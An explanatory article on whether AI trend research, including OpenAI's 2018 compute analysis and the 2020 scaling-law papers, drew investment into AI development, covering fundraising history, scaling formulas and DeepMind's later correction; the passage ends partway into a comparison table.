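# Scaling-law and forecasting research as a guide to AI investment

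## How a research finding can steer AI investment

Trend research on AI measures how fast the inputs and abilities of AI systems are growing and projects that growth forward. It covers how much computing power training uses, what that power costs, how well the resulting systems perform, and when AI might transform the economy. Since 2018, much of this work has come from people who worry that advanced AI could do great harm and want society to anticipate it.

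Developers and investors read the same research as policymakers. If a minister can learn from a chart that AI systems will be far more capable in five years, a fund manager can learn from it that somebody will be selling those systems. So research done for safety reasons may have brought money into AI development that would otherwise have come later, or not at all. When safety or governance work benefits the development of AI capabilities in this way, the benefit is called a spillover.

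### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters so that the network predicts its data better. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers.

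A language model learns by predicting how a text continues. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers test it on text held out of the training data and score each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 1 gives 0. The model's loss is the average score over all the held-out text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

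A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute. Researchers train a series of small models, record the loss of each, and extend the fitted curve to a larger model that nobody has trained yet. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve is very nearly a straight line. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) compares the three inputs to ingredients in a chemical reaction. Loss falls predictably when all three are scaled up together, but a shortage of one limits the gain from the others. OpenAI used this method to forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that took about 0.1% of the final model's resources, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023).

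Loss is an average, though, so a particular skill can improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. The smooth loss curve did not show at what size the model would learn to add.

### Reading a trend off a chart

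Suppose a chart shows the largest training run at 10^25 FLOP in January 2024 and at 2.5 × 10^26 in January 2026. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with each gridline ten times the one below it, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Compute has grown 25-fold in two years, or fivefold a year. That is about 4.64 doublings in 24 months, or one every 5.2 months. Extending the line by two years gives 6.25 × 10^27 FLOP in January 2028.

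The two points are invented, but the slope reflects real data. Training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

Small differences in the annual growth rate of training compute become large over several years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that rate is fourfold to sixfold, which compounds to between 256-fold and about 1,300-fold growth over four years. The choice of starting point also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains both a 125-fold and a roughly 3,000-fold projection for training compute by 2030, and these happen to match three and five years of fivefold growth.

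Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending, with a smaller contribution from better hardware. Extrapolating compute therefore largely means extrapolating how much companies and their backers will choose to spend. If they spend more because of the extrapolation, they help make it correct, which complicates using it to predict investment.

### Why people worried about AI measure it

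One motive is to learn how much time is left. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford this. Compute was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so for the trend to continue, the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the cost would reach $20 billion in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. That was about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. By then, on a median estimate, a single experiment would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for eighteen years of life, which Carey took as one rough and contestable marker for human-level AI.

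Growth slowed long before it hit that ceiling. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that frontier training runs cost around $500 million in compute in early 2026. Carey's brain marker converts to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used about 5 × 10^26. The 2018 trend would have passed the marker by early 2022. Carey presented his figures as upper bounds on how long the trend could last, so the slowdown doesn't refute him, but an investor who simply extrapolated the trend would have expected training runs of about this size some three years too early.

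Researchers also measure trends so that others will take them seriously. A measured curve gives skeptics something to check, whereas a warning about a machine nobody has built rests mostly on argument. Informed intuition also had a poor record of predicting AI progress. Bowman describes a competition in summer 2021 in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts, plenty of evidence and a cash incentive, predicted how well language models would do on two tasks over the next four years. By summer 2022, the models had already beaten the consensus forecast for 2024.

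*International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unreliable measurement among the main difficulties for policymakers, who risk underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances with little practical use. It recommends that they monitor concrete indicators. Training compute is an attractive indicator because developers can estimate it before a run begins and legislators can write a compute threshold into law.

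Scaling laws are useful to safety researchers as well as investors. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable skills as a source of risk in itself. Developers can easily buy progress because loss falls predictably with scale, but it is hard to foresee what the resulting models will be able to do.

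### Four routes from finding to spending

A research finding can steer AI investment most directly by reducing its risk. In a speculative research project, a company spends an open-ended sum on an uncertain result. Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, because a developer can calculate how much it will cost to train a model to a given loss and, if something customers pay for improves smoothly as the loss falls, can estimate the return as well. Bowman similarly argues that a research team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be worth something.

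Ganguli and his co-authors worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Bowman divided his time between Anthropic and New York University, so they were well placed to observe how AI developers use scaling laws. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes many developers and investors as treating scaling laws as guidance for major investment decisions. But none of the three works identifies a particular investment that went ahead because of a scaling law.

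The argument also has a weakness, because a lower loss does not guarantee more revenue. Bowman likens a developer who funds a larger model to the buyer of a "mystery box", who is confident of getting valuable new abilities but cannot predict which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, but the company still discontinued it. The claim that perceived risk fell is therefore about what investors believed, and they could have been wrong.

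A finding can also show which input to buy. An appendix to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* describes how developers use scaling laws to find the lowest loss they can reach with a fixed compute budget, and allocate resources accordingly. They also test whether a design change still helps in larger models. If it doesn't, they can move their engineers' time to scaling. Outside investors can apply similar reasoning to suppliers. If compute is the scarce input, chipmakers, data center owners and electricity sellers stand to gain, whichever developer succeeds.

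Investors need to know when demand will change because data centers take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that one drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run grows nearly thirtyfold during construction, so whoever finances the site is relying on some forecast of demand, even if it is unwritten. A single finding can help investors decide both when to invest and what to buy. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers train on more chips.

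Lastly, a finding can steer investment by drawing attention, without anyone using it in a calculation. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, other organizations announced language models of similar size. Ganguli and colleagues list Huawei, Baidu and Inspur in China, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. They think this reflects a strong economic incentive to build such models and a strong prestige incentive to announce them, since a large model helps an institution recruit researchers and sell unrelated services. The effect of the scaling research can't be separated from the effect of GPT-3 itself using this timeline, because a working product attracts imitators even if nobody has published a formula.

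### New money and existing shares

Different kinds of investment in AI have very different effects on how much compute a developer can buy. In primary funding, a fund buys newly issued shares from the developer, which receives the cash. In a secondary purchase, the fund buys existing shares, so the cash goes to their previous owner.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned stock-market listing, covers both new shares sold by the company and existing shares sold by some holders. Anthropic will receive nothing from the holders' sales. The offering could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, but the October filing left the share counts blank, so investors could not tell from it how much of that money would go to Anthropic.

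A secondary purchase can still help a developer indirectly. Heavy buying raises the share price, so the company gives up less ownership for each dollar it raises when it next issues shares. Early backers who can sell are also freer to fund the next venture. Both effects are weaker and slower than paying the developer directly. The same applies to a listed chipmaker, since a fund that buys its shares on the exchange does not finance a new factory.

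Primary funding takes time to turn into training compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reproduces figures from the filing showing that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026, and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Funding more quickly makes a company a credible customer, because large cash reserves let it sign long contracts for capacity. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, which Epoch AI attributes to rapid growth in both revenue and funding.

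### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case from 2018 onward.

1. Was the work motivated by safety? If it was ordinary commercial research, any effect on investment is no spillover. Motives are often mixed: Anthropic's researchers wrote about the dangers of scaling while their employer was building large models.

2. Who used it? A named person who cites a finding in an investment decision is good evidence. A general reputation is much weaker. Epoch AI advertises that leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind and governments trust its work, and it sells custom research, but an advertisement doesn't identify a decision.

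3. Did the user already know? Developers run their own scaling experiments, and Ganguli and colleagues trace the basic pattern to work by Hestness and others in 2017. Publication may teach a leading laboratory nothing and still be news to a rival or a pension fund.

4. Did money move because of it? This asks for the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. It is the hardest of the four, because investors nearly always had other reasons. Amazon and Google fund Anthropic and also sell it computing power, as Hindustan Times reports, so they gain a customer along with a stake. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and an investor looking at that number hardly needs a scaling law. In 2020 no language-model developer had such a number to show, and a forecast could carry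 more of the argument.

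## OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and compute*, a short analysis by two of its researchers, Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. They estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and argued that society should prepare for much more capable systems. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with nothing to sell. The journalist Karen Hao later reported that compute trends had convinced its leaders that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money. If so, this is an early case of trend research leading to investment, which went to the researchers' own employer.

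### How the researchers estimated compute

Hernandez and Amodei plotted 15 systems. They chose ones that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate how much. The oldest was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the newest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs from late 2017. The rest included speech and translation systems, more image classifiers, and OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2.

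Their unit was the petaflop/s-day: 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Where a paper described its network fully, they counted operations directly. In one version of ResNet, an image classifier, a single pass over one picture takes 11.4 billion paired multiplications and additions. Counting both halves of each pair doubles that figure. Training triples it again, because the program must also work backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. ResNet's developers used 1.2 million pictures and went through the whole set 128 times, so the total is

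11.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 128 ≈ 10^19 operations,

or about 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

For papers with less detail, Hernandez and Amodei multiplied the number of chips by the chips' top speed, the days of training, and a guess at the fraction of that speed the program used, usually a third. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips for between five and six days, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A direct count gives 0.0054, so the two methods agree well for AlexNet. The estimate for Google's translation system is much less certain. They reasoned that the production version had needed 10 to 100 times more compute than the published training details implied, so they multiplied by about 32, the geometric midpoint.

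OpenAI aimed for compute estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend this steep. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, roughly 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings, which take just over five years at 3.4 months each. If the AlexNet estimate were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, the doubling time between the two would still be only 4.1 months.

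A 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, every year. OpenAI first published the figure as 3.5 months, which is why early replies use that number. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which the forecasting group AI Impacts posted a day after the analysis appeared, reproduces the original wording, including a caption that puts the fitted line at 3.43 months. The correction to 3.4 therefore only fixed the rounding. OpenAI also changed the doubling time it used for Moore's law, the chip industry's old rule of thumb, from 18 months to two years. This change made more difference because it lowered the increase expected under Moore's law over the same period from 12-fold to 7-fold, so the 300,000-fold rise looked even more remarkable.

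The choice of systems is a bigger weakness than the arithmetic. A chart of record-breaking runs shows how much compute the heaviest users used, but work that needs little compute can matter more. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the version of the analysis on OpenAI's site, has an appendix of important results that needed little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its rivals. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one part in 21,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used. The programs at the top of the chart played board games, so an investor who looked only there for promising research would have missed the transformer.

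### What Hernandez and Amodei wanted from it

OpenAI's stated aim was to encourage preparation for "systems far outside today's capabilities", which it thought worthwhile if the trend continued. It said it was critical to start work immediately on both safety and malicious use, and it wanted policymakers to get ahead of the trend instead of reacting late. It also admitted that past growth could not show how long the trend would last or what would happen along the way.

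OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most results came from one to eight graphics chips. By 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and newer training methods then raised the limit further. The hardware for the largest runs had still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. A rich company could conclude from these figures that outspending the whole field would cost very little. OpenAI expected that the trend could continue for several more years, given enough economic incentive.

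The analysis was partly motivated by safety, but OpenAI also used it for recruitment. The page ended with a notice seeking researchers, policy staff and infrastructure engineers. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. It also suggested that policymakers consider more public funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was getting expensive.

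### OpenAI's turn to outside capital

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), published in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's leaders studied compute trends and became convinced that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the article, says the pressure came from the need to keep pace with corporate rivals such as DeepMind. The study Hao describes can't have been the published 2018 analysis, because OpenAI turned to investors before that analysis appeared.

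According to OpenAI's March 2024 post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its staff began calculating in early 2017 how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, might plausibly require. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million in total from Musk, its co-founder, and a little over $90 million from other donors.

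The company wrote this while Musk was suing it over its departure from the nonprofit model, so it had a motive to make the change look unavoidable. But the emails that emerged from the dispute support its dates. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, with many passages redacted. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the smallest computing cluster a competitive laboratory needed had become 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted ten times as many graphics chips within two months.

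A month later Sutskever sent a longer memo, "The business of building AGI", which comes close to the reasoning Hao describes. He observed that Google had recently used a hundred times the usual compute to design an image classifier, and estimated that its Brain team had around 100,000 graphics chips; OpenAI had 600. He proposed 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million in capital expenditure, and wanted hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI, and asked Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to discuss where the money would come from.

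Sutskever also expected AI hardware to get ten times faster each year for four or five years, which would let a laboratory increase its compute at that rate on a fairly stable budget. Hernandez and Amodei's 2018 analysis found a similar growth rate in training compute, but the growth came mainly from buying more chips. In that case, a laboratory's budget must grow nearly as fast as its compute, so their result made the funding problem look worse than Sutskever's memo had.

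Someone at OpenAI could have known the trend in early 2017 from the older points on the chart, although the two newest did not exist yet. Hernandez and Amodei estimate that Google's 2016 translation system used about 13,600 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, which works out to a doubling every 3.5 months. Hao's account is therefore plausible if she means internal work that came before the publication.

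The emails include many other reasons for wanting more money. The Dota bot improved with every additional machine, and Musk worried about Google and about China's plans for AI. The day after the memo, he told Brockman that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. They spent the late summer negotiating over a for-profit company and discussed an initial raise of $200 million to $1 billion, but the talks collapsed in September over Musk's demand for control.

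In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, wrote in an email to Musk that history suggested compute, data and infrastructure drove progress in AI. He argued that OpenAI's funding model could never reach the scale needed to compete with Google, and proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding the research from car sales. OpenAI's leaders agreed that it needed more money but rejected the Tesla plan. Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

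By late March, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was planning an investment with a capped return. Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed, reported that four or five large companies were interested and seemed willing to invest just to gain access. In late April she wrote that Altman wanted to move on a first round within four to six weeks. *AI and compute* came out about three weeks later. The timing suggests a link between the publication and the fundraising, but there is no direct evidence of one in the released emails.

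In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement that explicitly used the compute trend to explain OpenAI's new structure. OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" company under the control of the nonprofit, with returns for the first investors limited to 100 times their stake. The explanation begins with "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field". According to the draft, this growth had forced OpenAI to scale faster than planned and would require many billions of dollars. Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla had already led the first investment round. OpenAI's leaders had started planning a new structure almost two years before the draft.

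Altman added that he was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment with someone he did not name. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. This was primary funding, and Microsoft had commercial reasons to provide it. Its draft terms from 2016 had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, hoping to attract developers to its cloud service, Azure. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, December 2024) also includes an email from late 2018 in which Altman was arranging to move the laboratory's computing from Google to Microsoft. Microsoft was investing in its own customer, as Amazon and Google later did with Anthropic. The correspondence doesn't show whether anyone at Microsoft had considered the 2018 chart.

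The trial of Musk's lawsuit added little about causes. A jury sided with OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict was advisory and rested on Musk having sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains. Musk had testified that he supported a for-profit entity but objected to the way Altman and Brockman had let it overshadow the nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Both sides accepted that building AI would take enormous sums, a point that O'Brien (2026) also drew from the trial in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* This is probably true, since opponents in court agreed on it, but OpenAI's leaders could have recognized the need for capital from their own experiments and Google's budget without measuring any trend.

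### Use outside OpenAI

Within weeks, Brockman told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware alone, as Carey notes. OpenAI's addendum mentions further testimony to Congress in favor of academic funding, and a proposal to the US standards agency, NIST, for shared compute clusters on which universities and companies could test the safety of AI systems. This doesn't show that Congress or NIST acted on what OpenAI told them.

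The evidence for chipmakers and investors is weaker still. Investors were already funding AI chip startups before the chart existed. Hernandez and Amodei cited the many startups developing such chips as a reason to expect more growth, and OpenAI had discussed a merger with one of them, Cerebras, in July 2017. Investors may well have seen the chart in a chip company's sales pitch, since it showed demand for arithmetic growing more than tenfold a year. Among OpenAI's own backers, the only motive on record before publication is the large companies' wish for access.

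### Objections to the trend

Carey estimated that the trend would exceed the research budget of Amazon or Google within about four and a half years, so Brockman's five-year forecast already required more than the private sector could pay. Governments could fund the trend for slightly longer. The United States spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project, and a similar effort in 2018 would have cost $200 billion, a level the trend would have reached in five to six years. Even if new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could continue for only another three or four years.

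If the trend in Carey's figures continued, a single experiment would cost $20 trillion, the whole of US GDP when he wrote, sometime between 2025 and 2027. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) projected the cost again in 2022 and also judged the trend unsustainable. They expected cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties to slow it, and concluded that progress over the next decade could not come from added compute alone.

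Both projections assume that more compute had produced more progress, and estimate how long anyone could keep paying for it. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, questioned how much progress the compute had produced. What AI had achieved between 2012 and 2017 was already known, so if it had taken far more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. Someone who had assumed that compute grew at the pace of Moore's law would have attributed that progress to fewer than three doublings. The true number was about 18, so each doubling had produced less than a sixth as much progress as this person believed.

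Garfinkel observed that people in other fields treat fast-growing research spending as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their budgets rise exponentially while new medicines arrive at the same rate as before. If AI was similar, progress would slow when the money ran out, and the results by then would be disappointing. He allowed that faster growth in compute could still bring human-level AI closer, whatever the returns so far, if a certain amount of compute, perhaps what the human brain uses, was nearly enough to produce it. But he doubted that anyone could establish every step of this argument. Brockman had used the trend to argue that AGI might be near, but Garfinkel thought the data alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of how near it was.

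His reply matters for investment because it shows how little an investor could learn from the chart. The same 300,000-fold rise is consistent with a technology that yields gains for every extra dollar spent and with one whose returns fall sharply. Anyone who invested in AI because of the chart was also relying on some other belief about what compute achieves.

### Growth since 2018

Growth in training compute did slow down. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used an estimated 3,100 times as much, whereas the 2018 trend would have produced growth of more than 100 million-fold over that period. The five more years of roughly tenfold annual growth that Brockman described would have led to about 10^28 FLOP in 2023, and Grok 4 used far less than that two years later.

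The slowdown was also uneven. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. Extrapolating back five years from Grok 4 at that rate gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the leading language models of 2020 probably used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. The record for training compute seems to have barely moved for nearly three years, and Microsoft invested in OpenAI midway through that period. A later recount with more systems found a longer doubling time, even when it included the years before 2018.

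Carey and CSET were right that the trend could not last. Garfinkel was also right about the slowdown, but his pessimistic reading implied disappointing results, and developers built GPT-3 and the models that followed it during the years of slower growth. They had moved their compute from game-playing programs to language models. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers measured how much better a language model gets for each increase in compute, which the 2018 chart had not shown.

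## OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law papers

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fits formulas for how a language model's loss falls with more parameters, data or compute. Four months later, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Some of the people who did the work say it came out of a safety team, although both papers look like research into building better models.

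### A safety team's research

Several of these researchers later founded Anthropic, and they recall their reasons for the scaling work in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation between the founders that Anthropic recorded. One founder says that the scaling work was part of the work of the safety team Dario Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team thought that forecasting AI trends would persuade people to take both the team and the problem of safety seriously. Another founder agrees.

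They also wanted larger models for a safety technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and further training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. According to the founders, the language models of the time "weren't smart enough" for this to work, and one of them calls that "the whole reason" for scaling the models up. Many people then feared that a powerful AI might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with people. A model trained on human writing would at least have to learn much of what people leave unsaid.

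When a colleague asks why he works on AI, Jared Kaplan answers that he had been in physics for a long time, got bored, and wanted to spend more time with his friends. One of those friends kept showing him results from AI models until he accepted how general they were.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" is closer to Kaplan's answer and gives no safety motive. Kaplan and colleagues compare their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules, and they hope that someone will find the "statistical mechanics" that explains them. They chose language because the world's text provides plenty of data and because performance can range from very poor to very good. The only hint of another purpose is in the acknowledgments, where they thank Paul Christiano, a safety researcher; Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts when transformative AI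 will arrive; and Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis.

The founders are speaking in retrospect, and they run a company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety, which gives them a reason to remember the work this way. But their account isn't entirely flattering, since it makes a safety team partly responsible for the race to build larger models. "The whole reason" is surely too strong for OpenAI as a company, which had needed outside capital since 2017 and wanted to keep up with Google. Amodei gave a more mixed account to Fortune (2023). He said his group believed, more than most of their colleagues, that models would keep improving with more compute, with "almost no end to this", but they also believed that scaling alone was not enough.

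The scaling work therefore counts as partly motivated by safety, and any investment it caused is at least partly a spillover from safety research. A reader of the paper in 2020 could not have known about this motivation.

### How the experiments worked

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. It contains about 23 billion tokens, and they kept 660 million of these for testing. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the parameters that represent the vocabulary, because the trend was much cleaner without them. A standard run had 250,000 steps. At each step the model processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens and adjusted its parameters. A full run therefore covered about 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection.

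"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a model's shape hardly affected its loss as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A developer can therefore predict the loss without settling every detail of the design, which makes the results much easier to use.

Next they varied one input at a time and made sure that nothing else was holding the model back. In each case a power law fitted the results, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. The three formulas are:

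- for parameters, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters;
- for data, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens;
- for compute, L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is in petaflop/s-days and the developer has chosen the best model size for that budget.

The exponent determines how steeply the loss falls. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Doubling the data multiplies it by 0.94, and doubling the compute by 0.97. Compute has the smallest exponent because a developer must divide it between a larger model and more training. The compute formula fit the results over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end of that range.

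### What tenfold compute buys

With one petaflop/s-day of compute, the formula gives a loss of (3.1 × 10^8)^0.050, or 2.66. With ten, the loss is 2.66 × 10^−0.05 = 2.37, which is 11% lower. At a loss of 2.66, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7.0%, and at 2.37 this rises to 9.4%. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.11.

The returns diminish quickly. Each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2^20). A finance director could reasonably see this as an argument against scaling, but the formula appealed to developers because they could use it to predict the size of an improvement before paying for it, and because compute was getting cheaper.

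The scaling laws did not show what a lower loss was worth. Loss is averaged over text that, for the most part, no customer pays a model to produce, and a skill that customers would pay for can appear suddenly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. Kaplan and colleagues thought it important to check whether lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. They pointed out that smooth growth in an economy does not reveal which technologies are behind it.

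Revenue also depends on what the model costs to run and what competitors charge. Those competitors can use the same published scaling law. If three companies each spend ten times more and get the same 11% improvement, most of the benefit may go to their customers.

### The advice to build larger models

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less data or a small one on more. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Doubling the model therefore means halving the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, and concluded that most of any additional compute should go into model size. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a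 model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also advised training larger models and stopping early, suggesting that "big models may be more important than big data." Researchers usually trained until the loss had almost stopped falling, perhaps 2% above the lowest value the model could reach. The paper estimated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped about 10% above its own lowest value, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, which would reduce spending on chips.

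Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their formulas, so they couldn't say when to trust them. The formulas also contradict each other if extended far enough. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, the compute formula starts to predict a lower loss than the data formula allows for the amount of text that efficient training would use. They expected their laws to break down at or before this point, although their estimate of where it lies could be off by a factor of ten either way. They guessed that the loss there, about 1.7, might be close to the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can get below.

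### GPT-3 as a bet on scale

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The largest previous language model had 17 billion, according to the paper. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took 3.2 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. That was roughly twice the compute used for AlphaGo Zero and about 270 times that of a standard run with the largest model in the scaling experiments. It was also within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down.

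GPT-3 is the clearest case of someone acting on the scaling results, but the people who used the results were largely the researchers who had found them, so they didn't need to learn them from a publication. Anthropic's founders remember working together on GPT-2, then scaling laws, then GPT-3.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* cites an estimate that GPT-3 cost several million dollars to train, under 1% of the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in July 2019. That investment came six months before the scaling paper was published, so the paper can't have caused it, though Microsoft might have seen earlier results in private.

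Outsiders could see that GPT-3, given a few examples of a task in a request, would often do the task correctly without further training. A loss curve could not show them this. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat the best specialized systems working without reference material. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces a chart of average accuracy on 42 benchmarks, which rises with model size and rises fastest when the model gets several examples. Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure revenue either, but it is much closer than loss to something a customer might want.

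*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion in which experts found it remarkable that these abilities had come from scale alone. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### DeepMind's correction

DeepMind built an even larger model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared it with a power law fitted to smaller versions. The versions from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but Gopher clearly departed from it. Its developers thought that either Gopher had too little training or the power law was failing at that size.

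An investor would have wanted to know whether the scaling law was failing, in which case larger budgets would soon stop producing better models, or whether DeepMind had given Gopher too little training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that DeepMind had divided its compute budget badly, making Gopher too large and training it on too little data.

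They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the best division of compute in three ways. They trained each model size for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They then fixed nine compute budgets and tried a range of sizes within each. Every budget produced a U-shaped curve, with its bottom at the best size. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

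L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is for too little data. The best division of compute balances the two penalties. In the three methods, model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. In the 2020 paper, model size grew as C^0.73.

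Suppose a developer starts with a model of 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, which is about right according to Hoffmann and colleagues. The two sets of advice quickly diverge as the budget grows:

| Compute | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
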